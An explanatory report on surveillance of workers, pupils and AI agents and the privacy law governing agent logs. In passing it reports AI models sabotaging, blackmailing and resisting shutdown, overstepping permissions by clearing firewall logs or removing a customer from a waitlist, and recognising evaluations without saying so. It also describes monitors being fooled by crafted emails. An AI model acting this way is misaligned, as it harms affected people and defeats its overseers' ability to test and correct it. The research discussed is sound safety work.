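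**Feedback** lets workers benefit from being monitored. In Schlund and Zitek's last experiment, people who imagined working in a call centre felt less loss of autonomy and were less inclined to resist when the algorithm was meant to help them improve rather than to evaluate them. The job was imagined, but the result fits the call-centre field study, where assessments could lead to coaching. It would be hard to give useful feedback based only on a count of keystrokes.

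Giving workers **a say in the design** matters partly because they know which measurements are misleading. The housekeeper could have told the hotel about the towels before it set a target. Thiel and colleagues also found that people who felt fairly treated lost less of their sense of agency. Fair treatment includes a real chance to object or correct an error. Consulting workers after the employer has bought the software probably helps less.

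In October 2024 the US Department of Labor recommended several of these protections, including human oversight, openness about what employers collect, and a way for workers to correct data used in important decisions. According to GAO, the department had removed the guidance from its website by January 2025. Other agencies withdrew related guidance that year. The agencies that investigate workers' complaints don't track which complaints involve digital surveillance, so official figures won't show whether the withdrawal made a difference.

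### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026 Meta told staff that its Model Capability Initiative (MCI) would record how US employees use their computers, so that AI agents could learn to do the same. The recordings would include mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional snapshots of the screen, according to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, a Reuters report in iTnews. Meta said its models still struggled with simple things such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

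The company promised to use the data only to train models, not to assess performance, and said it had safeguards for sensitive content but didn't specify what they excluded. Entrepreneur's *This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable* adds that the tool ran only on company devices and in approved programs, which included Gmail and Google Chat. When an employee asked how to opt out, the chief technology officer replied that nobody could opt out on a work laptop.

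Staff worried that the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. Some also feared that they were training their replacements. That fear was plausible, since Meta planned to cut 10% of its workforce from May and its technology chief described a future in which agents "primarily do the work". More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

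In late May it emerged that the tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites. CNA's *Meta tool to track employee mouse clicks on collision course*, also from Reuters, reports that the tool captured emails and chat messages that people outside the US sent to American colleagues. One employee analysed the tool's logs and concluded that it also collected web addresses, copied text and code changes, and stored them unencrypted. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but didn't answer questions about the details.

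Meta also told staff that it separated the data from employees' identities, and so couldn't look up or delete one person's records. This protects people less than it appears to, because a private conversation can identify the participants even without their names, and they then can't have it deleted. Legal experts quoted by Reuters thought European law would probably prohibit such monitoring.

Meta promised to use the data for a fairly narrow purpose, but that promise didn't limit how much it collected. Meta said it was interested in how people interact with computers, not in what was on their screens. If so, volunteers working with made-up documents could have supplied many of the examples. A similar tool on Ruth's laptop would have recorded Maya's email about her father, even though Maya has never worked for the university.

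On 2 June Meta began letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta scales back internal mouse-tracking tech plan, citing staff concerns* (2026). Pausing can keep an employee's tax form out of the recording if she remembers to do it, but it doesn't protect a colleague whose message arrives while the tool is running.

Then, on 18 June, Meta discovered that the whole company could access the tracking data. It applied a fix within four hours, but the fix didn't work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach* (2026). On 22 June an engineer warned that all staff could still reach the databases, and Meta announced that it would pause the tracking. Paul and Singh report in *Meta to pause internal mouse-tracking tech while examining data security issues* that the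 exposed material included private conversations, full prompts to AI tools and data on people's performance. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

The programme was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard reported that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta hasn't explained how it used the recordings it had already made, or whether it trained any models on them.

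## What carries over from schools and workplaces to AI agents?

Schools and employers limit what people can reach, check what they do and investigate when something goes wrong. Security agencies now recommend much the same for AI agents. *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, advice from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, suggests treating an agent "a little like an employee". The comparison helps in deciding what an agent may open but is a poor guide to whom monitoring harms.

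### The agent as an insider

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) argues that the concept of insider threat applies to AI as well as to people. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) starts from the US government's definition, under which an insider uses authorised access to do harm, knowingly or not. Since malice isn't required, an agent that included Jo's confidential information in a reply to Maya would be a small case of insider risk.

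Employers handle this risk partly by limiting access, but employees who change roles often keep their old permissions, which security staff call privilege creep. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in four other countries, describes a procurement agent with the same problem. The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then approve payments, and the log records the approvals as the trusted agent's own actions.

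Separation of duties means nobody can take a sensitive action and also approve it or erase the evidence. In another of ASD's scenarios, someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. In the student-services office, the agent proposes a reply, Ruth releases it and the gateway writes the log. A second agent in Ruth's place would separate these duties less well than a second clerk would. *Governing AI Agents* warns that monitoring agents have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor, so one cleverly written email might fool both.

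Audits work only if somebody is responsible for acting on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants organisations to decide, before deploying an agent, who owns it, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it.

Graduated trust is harder to transfer. A new clerk gets more freedom after a few good months, and GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists similar advice to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence grows. But the clerk remains the same person, while a provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Martin and Mercer also describe "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers gradually change an agent's instructions. An agent's good record should therefore count only for the model and instructions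 that produced it.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the insider risks from AI models and from staff "functionally indistinguishable". Much of their evidence of sabotage and blackmail comes from controlled tests, and they accept that models may not behave that way once deployed. The attack on Hugging Face a month later reached a real company, though the agents were taking part in a test at the time. Martin and Mercer add that many established practices for managing human insiders have little evidence behind them. Limits on access still make sense because they work the same way whether an agent is misaligned, mistaken or under an attacker's control.

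Pirch and colleagues reach similar limits through a different comparison. They treat the agent as an untrusted user of an operating system and the runtime as the kernel, which decides what the user may access. The agent is never exempted from these limits for good behaviour. This seems the better model for student records, since the rule against opening another student's file should still apply after a year without mistakes.

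### What agency law can lend

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others, known as principals. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses it to ask what an AI agent should disclose, how far its authority extends and whose interests it serves. Some of the rules also suit AI agents. For example, a human agent can usually hand work to a subagent only if the principal has agreed, or in an emergency when the principal cannot be reached. The office could apply the same rule before its agent passes Maya's email to another agent.

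*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) recommends using agency law as a list of harms to avoid, without applying it directly to AI agents. This approach also helps with an objection in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which points out that such work relies on the common law and leaves out civil law and other legal systems. A university in a civil-law country can still ask who authorised an agent to share a student's email, even if the country's courts would answer differently.

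### Five points of comparison

| | Pupils and workers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the intrusion | Mainly the person under surveillance | People who instruct the agent, approve its work or write to it |
| How much a system can record | Activity on certain accounts and devices | Nearly every step that passes through the runtime |
| Whether being watched changes behaviour | People hide things, and some break more rules | Many models can recognise a test, with mixed effects on what they do |
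| What sanctions do | Deter people, and sometimes harm them | Stop the agent without deterring it |
| Who can appeal | The person accused, often with difficulty | The agent can't, so the people it affects need a way to |

The first two rows have opposite implications for monitoring. An employer can't record everything a clerk says and thinks, and would wrong her by trying. Software can record an agent's messages and tool calls automatically, and this need not wrong the agent, but much of what it records is about people. ASD cautions that such logs can be long and repetitive, and that tools may act outside the monitored area, so even a full log can miss some actions.

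### How an agent's log exposes a clerk and a student

Suppose a manager lists every reply that Ruth (staff member S-3) approved last month. The time between each proposal and its approval shows how quickly she works, including the 21 seconds she spent on Maya's reply. Gaps between approvals show when she takes lunch, and a missing hour every Tuesday might be a medical appointment. The manager can see these patterns without an activity tracker, using timestamps that were each recorded for a good reason. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports advice to make agents' actions attributable to a particular system or user. When a person approves those actions, following that advice also creates a record of how that person works.

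The log can expose students even if the office stores their messages elsewhere. Suppose Sam writes three times in a term to postpone work during cancer treatment. The log has only references to his emails, but three entries under the same person number include the note "medical deferral form attached". Anyone who can link that number to Sam learns that he has been ill for much of the term, though not his diagnosis.

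The office can reduce both problems by restricting searches. An investigator with a complaint could open the session it concerns, but couldn't list a month of sessions by employee or student. If managers test approvals with planted drafts, they could look only at the office's overall result, without ranking Ruth against her colleagues. The form could also have a neutral name in the log.

All this assumes that the agent has no privacy interest of its own. Even if the law granted agents legal personhood, that alone wouldn't establish such an interest, because companies are legal persons too and auditors still read their books. Chopra and White set out a theory of legal personhood in 2011, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses it but doesn't advocate personhood for AI agents. If agents did have privacy interests, that would be a further reason to record less, in addition to the interests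 of Ruth and Sam.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

People who know they are being monitored may censor themselves. One pupil in Oklahoma, for example, stopped using her school device to look up questions about her period. The closest research on AI models is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell the transcripts of 413 tests from those of 333 real sessions. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. Some of this may reflect writing style, since the identity of the model that wrote a real session accounted for about 11% of the variation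 in how test-like the sessions seemed. The researchers partly corrected for that. They asked each model directly, so the scores don't show how often a model would suspect a test without being asked.

Models that recognise a test rarely mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activations of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet when the same models took an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses gave no sign of awareness. In one alignment evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, about 9% of transcripts contained explicit statements of awareness, according to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026). Someone reading the chain of thought would probably miss many cases in which the model recognised the test.

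The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how much models' own values biased their answers. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which editing open models' reasoning to add or remove remarks about being evaluated had at most small effects on their answers, and another in which similar edits changed how often models acted covertly. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so the office can't predict its own agent's behaviour from one result.

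Researchers can partly suppress this recognition. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), they adjusted the activations of QwQ, an open model, while it answered a set of harmful requests. QwQ showed signs of test awareness in 22.9% of cases without any adjustment, in none with one adjustment and in 54.7% with the opposite one. The office can't do this with a rented model.

Recognising a test also differs from self-censorship. The pupil changed what she did because someone might read her real searches. A model that recognises a test is more like a shop assistant who spots a mystery shopper. It may conclude that nothing in the test is real, and Li and colleagues note that it might then behave better because of the test or worse because it expects no consequences.

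*The Evaluation Differential* proposes limiting safety claims to the conditions tested. If the agent handles ten invented emails from "Test Student" perfectly, the office has learned only how it handles emails that look like tests. Real sessions would be better evidence, but reading them exposes students' private information. Old emails with the names and details changed are a reasonable compromise, though someone still has to read the originals to change them.

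Students who write to the agent could censor themselves, which is already a worry in schools. If Sam knows that software stores every message, he may not mention his treatment, and the office then can't offer him the adjustment he needs. A study of the agent's behaviour would not detect that loss.

### Sanctions and appeals

The theft-detection software in American restaurants worked mostly because waiters changed their behaviour, presumably to keep their jobs. An agent has no job to lose, and Kolt argues that giving agents something to lose could backfire, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt adds that agents often fail because they lack competence, which a penalty wouldn't fix.

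Revoking the agent's access therefore stops the immediate harm, but someone still has to change the instructions, the rules or the model to prevent a repeat. Penalties can influence the provider, the university and Ruth, who may be the only person named in the log and so the easiest to blame. Disciplining her for missing the sentence about Jo would be unfair if the office had asked her to approve dozens of nearly identical replies a day. It would also give staff a reason to approve as little as possible.

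People affected by an agent's actions need a way to appeal, even though the agent itself doesn't. ASD (2026) describes an incident, reported by ABC News in August, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant couldn't undo it. Nothing in the report suggests that the other customer had agreed to deal with an AI assistant. She might never find out why she lost her place, whereas a worker who disputes an alert at least knows which employer to complain to.

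The office's replies should therefore say that an agent helped write them, and should name a person who can check the log and correct mistakes. That person also has to accept complaints from people like Jo, who never asked the agent for anything.

### Personal agents in work and private accounts

Employers have long relied on separate laptops, phones and logins to keep work apart from private life. This also limited monitoring, since software on an employee's work laptop wouldn't normally record what she did on her own phone. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (2026), personal agents may make that separation insufficient. Anthropic introduced one, Claude Duet, on 21 October 2026, joining similar products from OpenAI, Meta and Google. These agents run largely in the provider's cloud and connect to a person's accounts,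 so it doesn't matter which device the person uses.

Suppose Ruth connects such an agent to her private calendar and her university mailbox. Its morning briefing lists Maya's deferral next to Ruth's dentist appointment. Maya's news about her father may now be stored in the agent's memory, under a private account that the university can't open. If Ruth approves a reply through this agent, the university has the email that went out, but the record of what Ruth saw and when she approved it is with the provider.

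The university can thus no longer see part of its own work, while Ruth's private life becomes easier to expose. In a lawsuit over Maya's deferral, the other side could ask for the briefing, and someone would have to remove the private entries one by one. Arnold & Porter note that a briefing may show how a person weighed work against private obligations that day. The agent might also read letters from Ruth's own lawyer while sorting her mail. Whether the letters would then lose their legal confidentiality is untested, but in February 2026 a New York judge denied such protection to 31 documents that a defendant had produced with a consumer AI tool.

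The university can forbid outside apps from connecting to its mailboxes, but some agents can still log in through a browser with passwords their users share, and such a login may look like an ordinary one by Ruth. An office agent with its own account and no connection to personal accounts would give staff some of the same help without mixing work and personal records. But it couldn't warn Ruth that a student meeting clashes with her dentist appointment, and that kind of help is the main reason people want a personal agent.

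## What do privacy laws let an institution record and read?

In Europe, an institution needs a legal reason to do anything with information about people, even to store it. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but separate statutes restrict intercepting messages, opening stored ones and disclosing student records, and the Constitution limits searches by public bodies. A log that is lawful in California could therefore be unlawful in France.

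### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, and Britain kept a very similar law after leaving. The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. For the student-services agent, the university is the controller. The company that hosts the model would normally be a processor, which may use the data only as the controller instructs.

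A controller needs one of six lawful bases to process personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. A private college could probably log its agent's work as a legitimate interest in security. A public university can't use that basis for its official tasks, so it would rely on its public task of running courses and exams, which must be grounded in EU or national law. Consent rarely works for monitoring staff, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

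Software can oversimplify these choices. C-Trace, a monitor that Kahani and colleagues built to check agents against the GDPR, requires prior consent for every purpose the deployer hasn't marked as a legitimate interest. That covers only two of the GDPR's six legal bases. A public university would have to add an exception for its public task, or the monitor would block lawful lookups.

An institution needs a further justification, from a list of ten, to record or read health data. The category is broad enough that in the 2003 Lindqvist case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a web page contained health data because it mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Maya's remark that her father is in hospital almost certainly counts too. Her consent wouldn't cover it because the information is about him, so the office would probably need to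 rely on a national law about student support.

Purpose limitation means the university must state why it collects data and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. To judge whether a new use is compatible, it considers how closely the purposes are linked, what the people whose data it holds would expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist. Data minimisation means the university may collect and use only the data it needs for the purpose, and storage limitation means it may keep the data only as long as the purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period, but the university must justify the one it chooses.

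People can also ask for a copy of their data, which they should normally receive within a month. This right covers logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), a man who had been a customer and employee of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his account. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why staff had looked, but usually not the names of employees who had followed instructions. Maya could therefore find out when the agent opened record 4417, but not necessarily that Ruth approved the reply.

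Jo's email is harder to handle because Maya has a claim to what it says about her, but giving her a copy mustn't harm other people's rights. The office could remove Jo's name, though Maya might still guess who wrote it from details only a flatmate would know.

A controller must assess the risks in writing before it starts any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs and advise that processing with two of them usually requires such an impact assessment. The agent's log has at least three: sensitive data, systematic monitoring and a new use of technology. Kahani and colleagues leave impact assessments out of C-Trace because a program that monitors a single session can't check whether the organisation has done an assessment.

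### Bărbulescu v. Romania

Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company banned personal use of its computers. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for about a week. It then confronted him with a 45-page transcript, which included messages to his fiancée and brother about his health and sex life, and dismissed him.

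In 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect the private life and correspondence of an employee whose company had monitored his messages. The company's ban on personal use of its computers wasn't enough to justify the monitoring, because an employer's rules can't eliminate private life at work altogether. The Romanian courts also hadn't checked whether the company had warned him that it might read the content of his messages.

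The Grand Chamber listed six factors for courts to weigh. The right-hand column applies them to the log of Ruth's approvals.

| Factor | Question for the office |
|---|---|
| Notice | Did Ruth know in advance that the log records her approvals and their times? |
| Extent | Does the log hold only times, or also what she wrote? For how long, and who can open it? |
| Reasons | Does the university have a legitimate reason, and a stronger one if it reads content? |
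| Alternatives | Would a less intrusive method do, such as office-wide totals? |
| Consequences | What will managers do with the results? |
| Safeguards | Can anyone read the content without having warned her? |

The court weighs these factors together, so monitoring can be lawful even when one of them isn't met. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it accepted that a supermarket had filmed its cashiers with hidden cameras for ten days without telling them, because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. Nobody suspects Ruth of anything, so the university would have no such excuse for failing to tell her.

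### Two French decisions on measuring work

France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million in December 2023. According to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), each worker's handheld scanner recorded every task, and Amazon used the data to calculate measures of quality, speed and inactivity. CNIL objected to three of these measures and to keeping all the data and measures for 31 days. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled in December 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

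| | CNIL, 2023 | Conseil d'État, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flag for two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart | Unlawful | Lawful: it finds possible errors and sets no pace |
| Flag for a scanner idle for over ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful: it ignores shorter pauses |
| Flag for shorter interruptions | Unlawful | Lawful: it covers only the time around scheduled breaks |
| All measures kept for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive |
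| Fine | €32 million | €15 million |

The court and CNIL disagreed partly about how much the third flag captured. CNIL describes it as covering any interruption of one to ten minutes, which is much broader than the minutes around a break. They agreed that Amazon couldn't show why it needed to store each measure for the full 31 days to assign, advise or assess workers. CNIL thought supervisors could rely on live data and, for example, weekly totals.

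By analogy, the office could probably flag an approval that took two seconds, since nobody can read a draft that fast. Keeping all of Ruth's approval times for months to assess her would be much harder to defend. Courts elsewhere in Europe could still decide differently, because the Conseil d'État declined to ask the EU's Court of Justice for a ruling that would have guided them all.

CNIL's other decision concerned a small property company that tracked some of its remote staff between September 2021 and October 2022. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) reports that the software monitored mouse and keyboard activity, and that the company could cut the pay of anyone who didn't explain idle time or make it up. According to another firm, Lewis Silkin (2025), the software counted people as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without any such activity. It also recorded the programs and websites they used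 and took screenshots at regular intervals, which managers set case by case.

CNIL found the tracking too intrusive for the company to rely on legitimate interest, so it had no lawful basis. The company had also informed staff poorly and done no impact assessment. CNIL fined the company €40,000, taking its size into account.

Several people shared one login to Amazon's video system, and the same was true of the property company's tracking software. CNIL objected in both cases because nobody could tell who had looked at what. The office should therefore give each person who may open a trace an individual login and record each time they use it.

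### Telling workers, and guidance on agents

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act will also require employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Such systems include AI intended to monitor and evaluate employees' performance and behaviour, according to Arthur Cox. The 2026 Omnibus postponed this duty and the Act's rules on logs until December 2027.

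Keeping a record of Ruth's approvals probably does not by itself make the student-services agent such a system. If the university bought an AI tool to score staff from that record, that tool would almost certainly be one. The GDPR requires the university to tell Ruth about the log regardless of how the agent is classified under the AI Act.

Regulators have said less about AI agents. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office published an early report on them in January 2026, which it doesn't present as formal guidance. The office holds organisations responsible for what their agents do with personal data. It warns against agents that collect too much data and against purposes broad enough to cover almost any task. The office would consider "help students" too broad. A narrower purpose, such as "answer questions about exams and deadlines", gives staff and software a standard to check the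 agent against.

Notices can also differ from what an agent does. In *AUDAGENT*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built a tool that turns a written privacy policy into rules about what data an agent may collect, why, who may receive it and how long anyone may keep it, then checks the agent's data flows against those rules. They found that many policies contain no explicit protection for highly sensitive data such as US social security numbers, so an agent can follow its policy and still break the law.

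### Reading messages under American law

The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting the content of a communication, which most appeals courts take to mean capturing it in transit. The Act allows interception if one party consents, unless the interceptor intends to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Since Maya writes to the university, the university is a party to the communication and can let its agent read her message. A separate exception lets a communication service provider intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. This exception probably covers a university that scans its own incoming mail for prompt injections.

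The Stored Communications Act restricts access to messages after they arrive, but exempts the organisation that provides the service. In *Fraser v. Nationwide* (2003), a federal appeals court applied this exemption to an insurance company that had searched an insurance agent's emails on its own server. The exemption wouldn't let the university open Ruth's private account, even if her personal agent had stored Maya's email there.

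About a dozen US states require everyone's consent for at least some recordings. California's law lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, and plaintiffs now use it to challenge AI tools. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called companies including Verizon and Hulu alleged that Google's customer-service AI had listened in, transcribed the calls and suggested answers to the human agents. Google argued that it only supplied a tool to those companies. In February 2025 the judge let the case continue because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own models. Other judges have instead asked whether the vendor actually used the data for itself.

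The decision means that a contract forbidding a provider to use the data may not end a lawsuit early. The judge did not find that Google broke the law, having to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. The legal risk is greater for a live chat than for the office's mailbox, where the agent reads messages that have already arrived. If the university adds a chat window, it should tell people, before they type anything, that an outside company's AI will process what they write.

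Some states, including New York, Connecticut and Delaware, require employers to notify workers of electronic monitoring. Since May 2022, private employers in New York that monitor email, phone or internet use must tell new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and post a notice. The New York law exempts untargeted processes that manage email solely to maintain or protect a computer system, and this exemption may well cover a prompt-injection scan. The law doesn't apply to the state itself, so a public university there could also be exempt.

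### Searches by public employers and schools

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches binds public universities but not private ones. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a state hospital searched the office of a psychiatrist they suspected of misconduct. The Supreme Court's leading opinion held that a public employer can conduct a work-related search without a warrant if it has reasonable grounds to start the search and keeps it within reasonable limits.

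The Court applied the same test to messages in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). A police sergeant kept exceeding the monthly limit on his work pager, and his chief wanted to know whether the limit was too low. Reviewers read two months of transcripts, leaving out messages he sent off duty. Of 456 messages sent on duty in one month, at most 57 concerned work. The Court found the search reasonable and avoided deciding whether he could expect any privacy in the messages.

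A lower court in the same case held that the pager company had broken the Stored Communications Act by giving the city the transcripts. The Supreme Court left that ruling in place. An employer's search can therefore be constitutional even if the company that supplied the messages had no right to disclose them.

For pupils, the main case is *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985). A teacher caught a 14-year-old smoking in a school toilet, and an assistant vice-principal searched her purse and found marijuana. The Supreme Court allowed the search because the assistant vice-principal had reasonable grounds to expect evidence that she had broken a rule. The Court left open whether a school always needs to suspect a particular pupil, and later allowed drug tests of athletes without such suspicion. The lawsuit in Lawrence, Kansas, over software that scans every pupil's account raises the same question. It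 is also uncertain how far *T.L.O.* applies to adults at a university.

### Student records

Under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), schools and universities that receive federal education funding normally need a student's consent to disclose personal information from education records. Staff with a legitimate educational interest may see this information without consent. An outside company may too, if it does work that staff would otherwise do and the university directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records. The university's contract with the model provider should therefore state that the university has this control.

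Education records are records that relate directly to a student and that the university, or someone acting for it, maintains. The file the agent opens is clearly an education record, but emails may not be. In 2009 a federal court in California held that emails about a pupil counted only if the education office had put them in his file. An agent's log sorted by student looks much more like a file than an ordinary inbox does, so by keeping such a log, the office might turn scattered emails into records that students can inspect.

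In America too, that would give Maya a claim to see what Jo wrote about her. If the university refused, she could complain to the Department of Education, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students can't sue to enforce FERPA.

### Five decisions for the student-services office

The table assumes a public university that has told staff and students about the agent and its log. "Settled" means a law or court decision answers the point fairly directly. "Inference" means the answer applies existing rules to a new situation, and a court could disagree.

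| May the university... | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Log full emails? | Settled: only as far as it needs to. Inference: yes, for weeks rather than years | Settled: federal interception law allows it for mail sent to the office. Inference: stricter state laws probably do too, once the mail has arrived |
| Scan them for injection? | Inference: yes, if it discards the scanner's copy afterwards | Inference: yes, as a party to the message and as the mail provider |
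| Read a flagged trace? | Settled: only for a stated purpose. Inference: yes, if few people can open it | Settled: the search must be reasonable. Inference: a real alert justifies reading that session |
| Reuse logs to rate Ruth? | Inference: no, if the log exists for security and complaints | Inference: usually yes, if its policies allow it |
| Keep everything for a year? | Settled: it must justify the period. Inference: no, not the full text | Settled: no general federal limit. State rules may require longer storage |

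Full emails are the hardest records to justify in Europe because the log with references already shows who did what. To keep the text, the office needs a further purpose, such as answering Jo's complaint. The office must also tell people when it gets their data from someone else, as with Maya's father, unless that would take disproportionate effort. A public privacy notice is probably enough for him, since writing to everyone students mention would mean collecting more addresses.

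The injection scan is easier to justify because the GDPR requires institutions to secure personal data. If the scanner deletes its copy when it finds nothing, the scan intrudes on privacy little more than the agent already does.

When a trace is flagged for a refused lookup, an investigator has a reason to open that session, and perhaps others with the same fault, but not everything Ruth approved this term. Similar limits helped make the search in Quon's case reasonable.

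European and American law differ most on whether the university may use security data to rate Ruth's performance. In Europe, the university would be using the data for a purpose that few employees would expect and that could keep her from being promoted. It could declare performance review as a purpose from the start, but it would still have to show why weekly totals weren't enough. An American university that had announced the practice would face few federal obstacles, although a union contract or state law might stop it.

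The ruling on Amazon's 31-day retention period was about detailed performance data, so it doesn't set a general limit for logs. The office may need its logs for longer, because a complaint about an email may arrive much later. In America, the office could break the law by deleting its replies too early, since many states require public bodies to keep certain correspondence for years and the replies may fall under such a rule.

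### When one law requires a log and another requires deletion

Suppose Maya asks the university in January to erase everything about her father. The GDPR gives people a right to erasure, except in some cases, such as when the controller needs the data for a legal obligation or a legal claim. If the agent counted as high-risk, the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months might be such an obligation. But that requirement doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise, and it covers logs of what the system did, not necessarily every word it read. The office could therefore often delete the sentence about her father while keeping the record that the agent sent a reply.

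C-Trace's erasure rule runs into the same conflict, because Kahani and colleagues keep a separate audit trace of every event, including blocked ones, so that a reviewer can check the monitor's decisions. If that trace holds the full text, it stores the text that the monitor kept out of the conversation.

The office can avoid most of this by dividing its log by purpose and giving each part its own readers and deletion date. The periods below are a proposal rather than legal limits, and a university whose state requires longer retention would have to extend them.

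| What it keeps | Why | Who can open it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries with references | To show who or what allowed each action | Investigators, one session at a time | One year |
| Text of ordinary sessions | To answer complaints | Two named people, who record a reason | Two months |
| Text of sessions with a refused call or a complaint | To investigate and correct mistakes | The same two people | Up to a year |
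| Totals for the whole office | To improve the service | Managers | As long as useful |
| Material for a lawsuit | To preserve evidence | Lawyers and named investigators | Until the case ends |

This keeps less data than storing the text for a year whenever the gate refers a case to a person. Most of those cases involve routine attachments, so the university would struggle to justify keeping all that text for a year. However, if Jo first complained after six months, the office could prove that Ruth had approved the reply but might no longer have its text.

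If Maya asks for erasure while Jo's complaint is open, the office can lock the relevant text instead of deleting it, and then use it only for limited purposes, such as a legal claim. The office also has to make sure the provider deletes its copy when deletion is due, because the university's deletion schedule doesn't automatically apply to the provider's servers.

### Courts can demand stored logs

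A court may order an institution to hand over anything it keeps. The clearest example is the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers are pursuing against OpenAI.

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI complained in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times wanted this even for chats that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. It didn't apply to education and enterprise plans, or to customers whose contracts already prevented OpenAI from keeping their data, but while it lasted, other businesses that built products on OpenAI's models couldn't count on the usual deletion after 30 days.

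The publishers also wanted to read logs. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, while Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) puts the first request at 120 million. The publishers accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million, but in October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats involving their works. Wang rejected the proposal in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. OpenAI has since complied.

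OpenAI argued that unrelated chats were irrelevant and private. Jones Walker explains that the court found them relevant to fair use, the defence that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. A broad sample could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the copyrighted works. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought these were adequately protected by the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting who may see the chats. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls, because users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI.

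That last point is weaker for an office agent, since people like Maya's father never chose to send it anything. Removing names might not protect them either. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it is still unclear how thoroughly OpenAI's process removed identifying information.

The sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. It excludes business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Anderson Kill adds that it excludes temporary and deleted chats, though a preservation order can stop later deletions from taking effect.

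In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law (2026), in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*). In July the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search for their work (Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaching the preservation order. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the 20 million chats, according to Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

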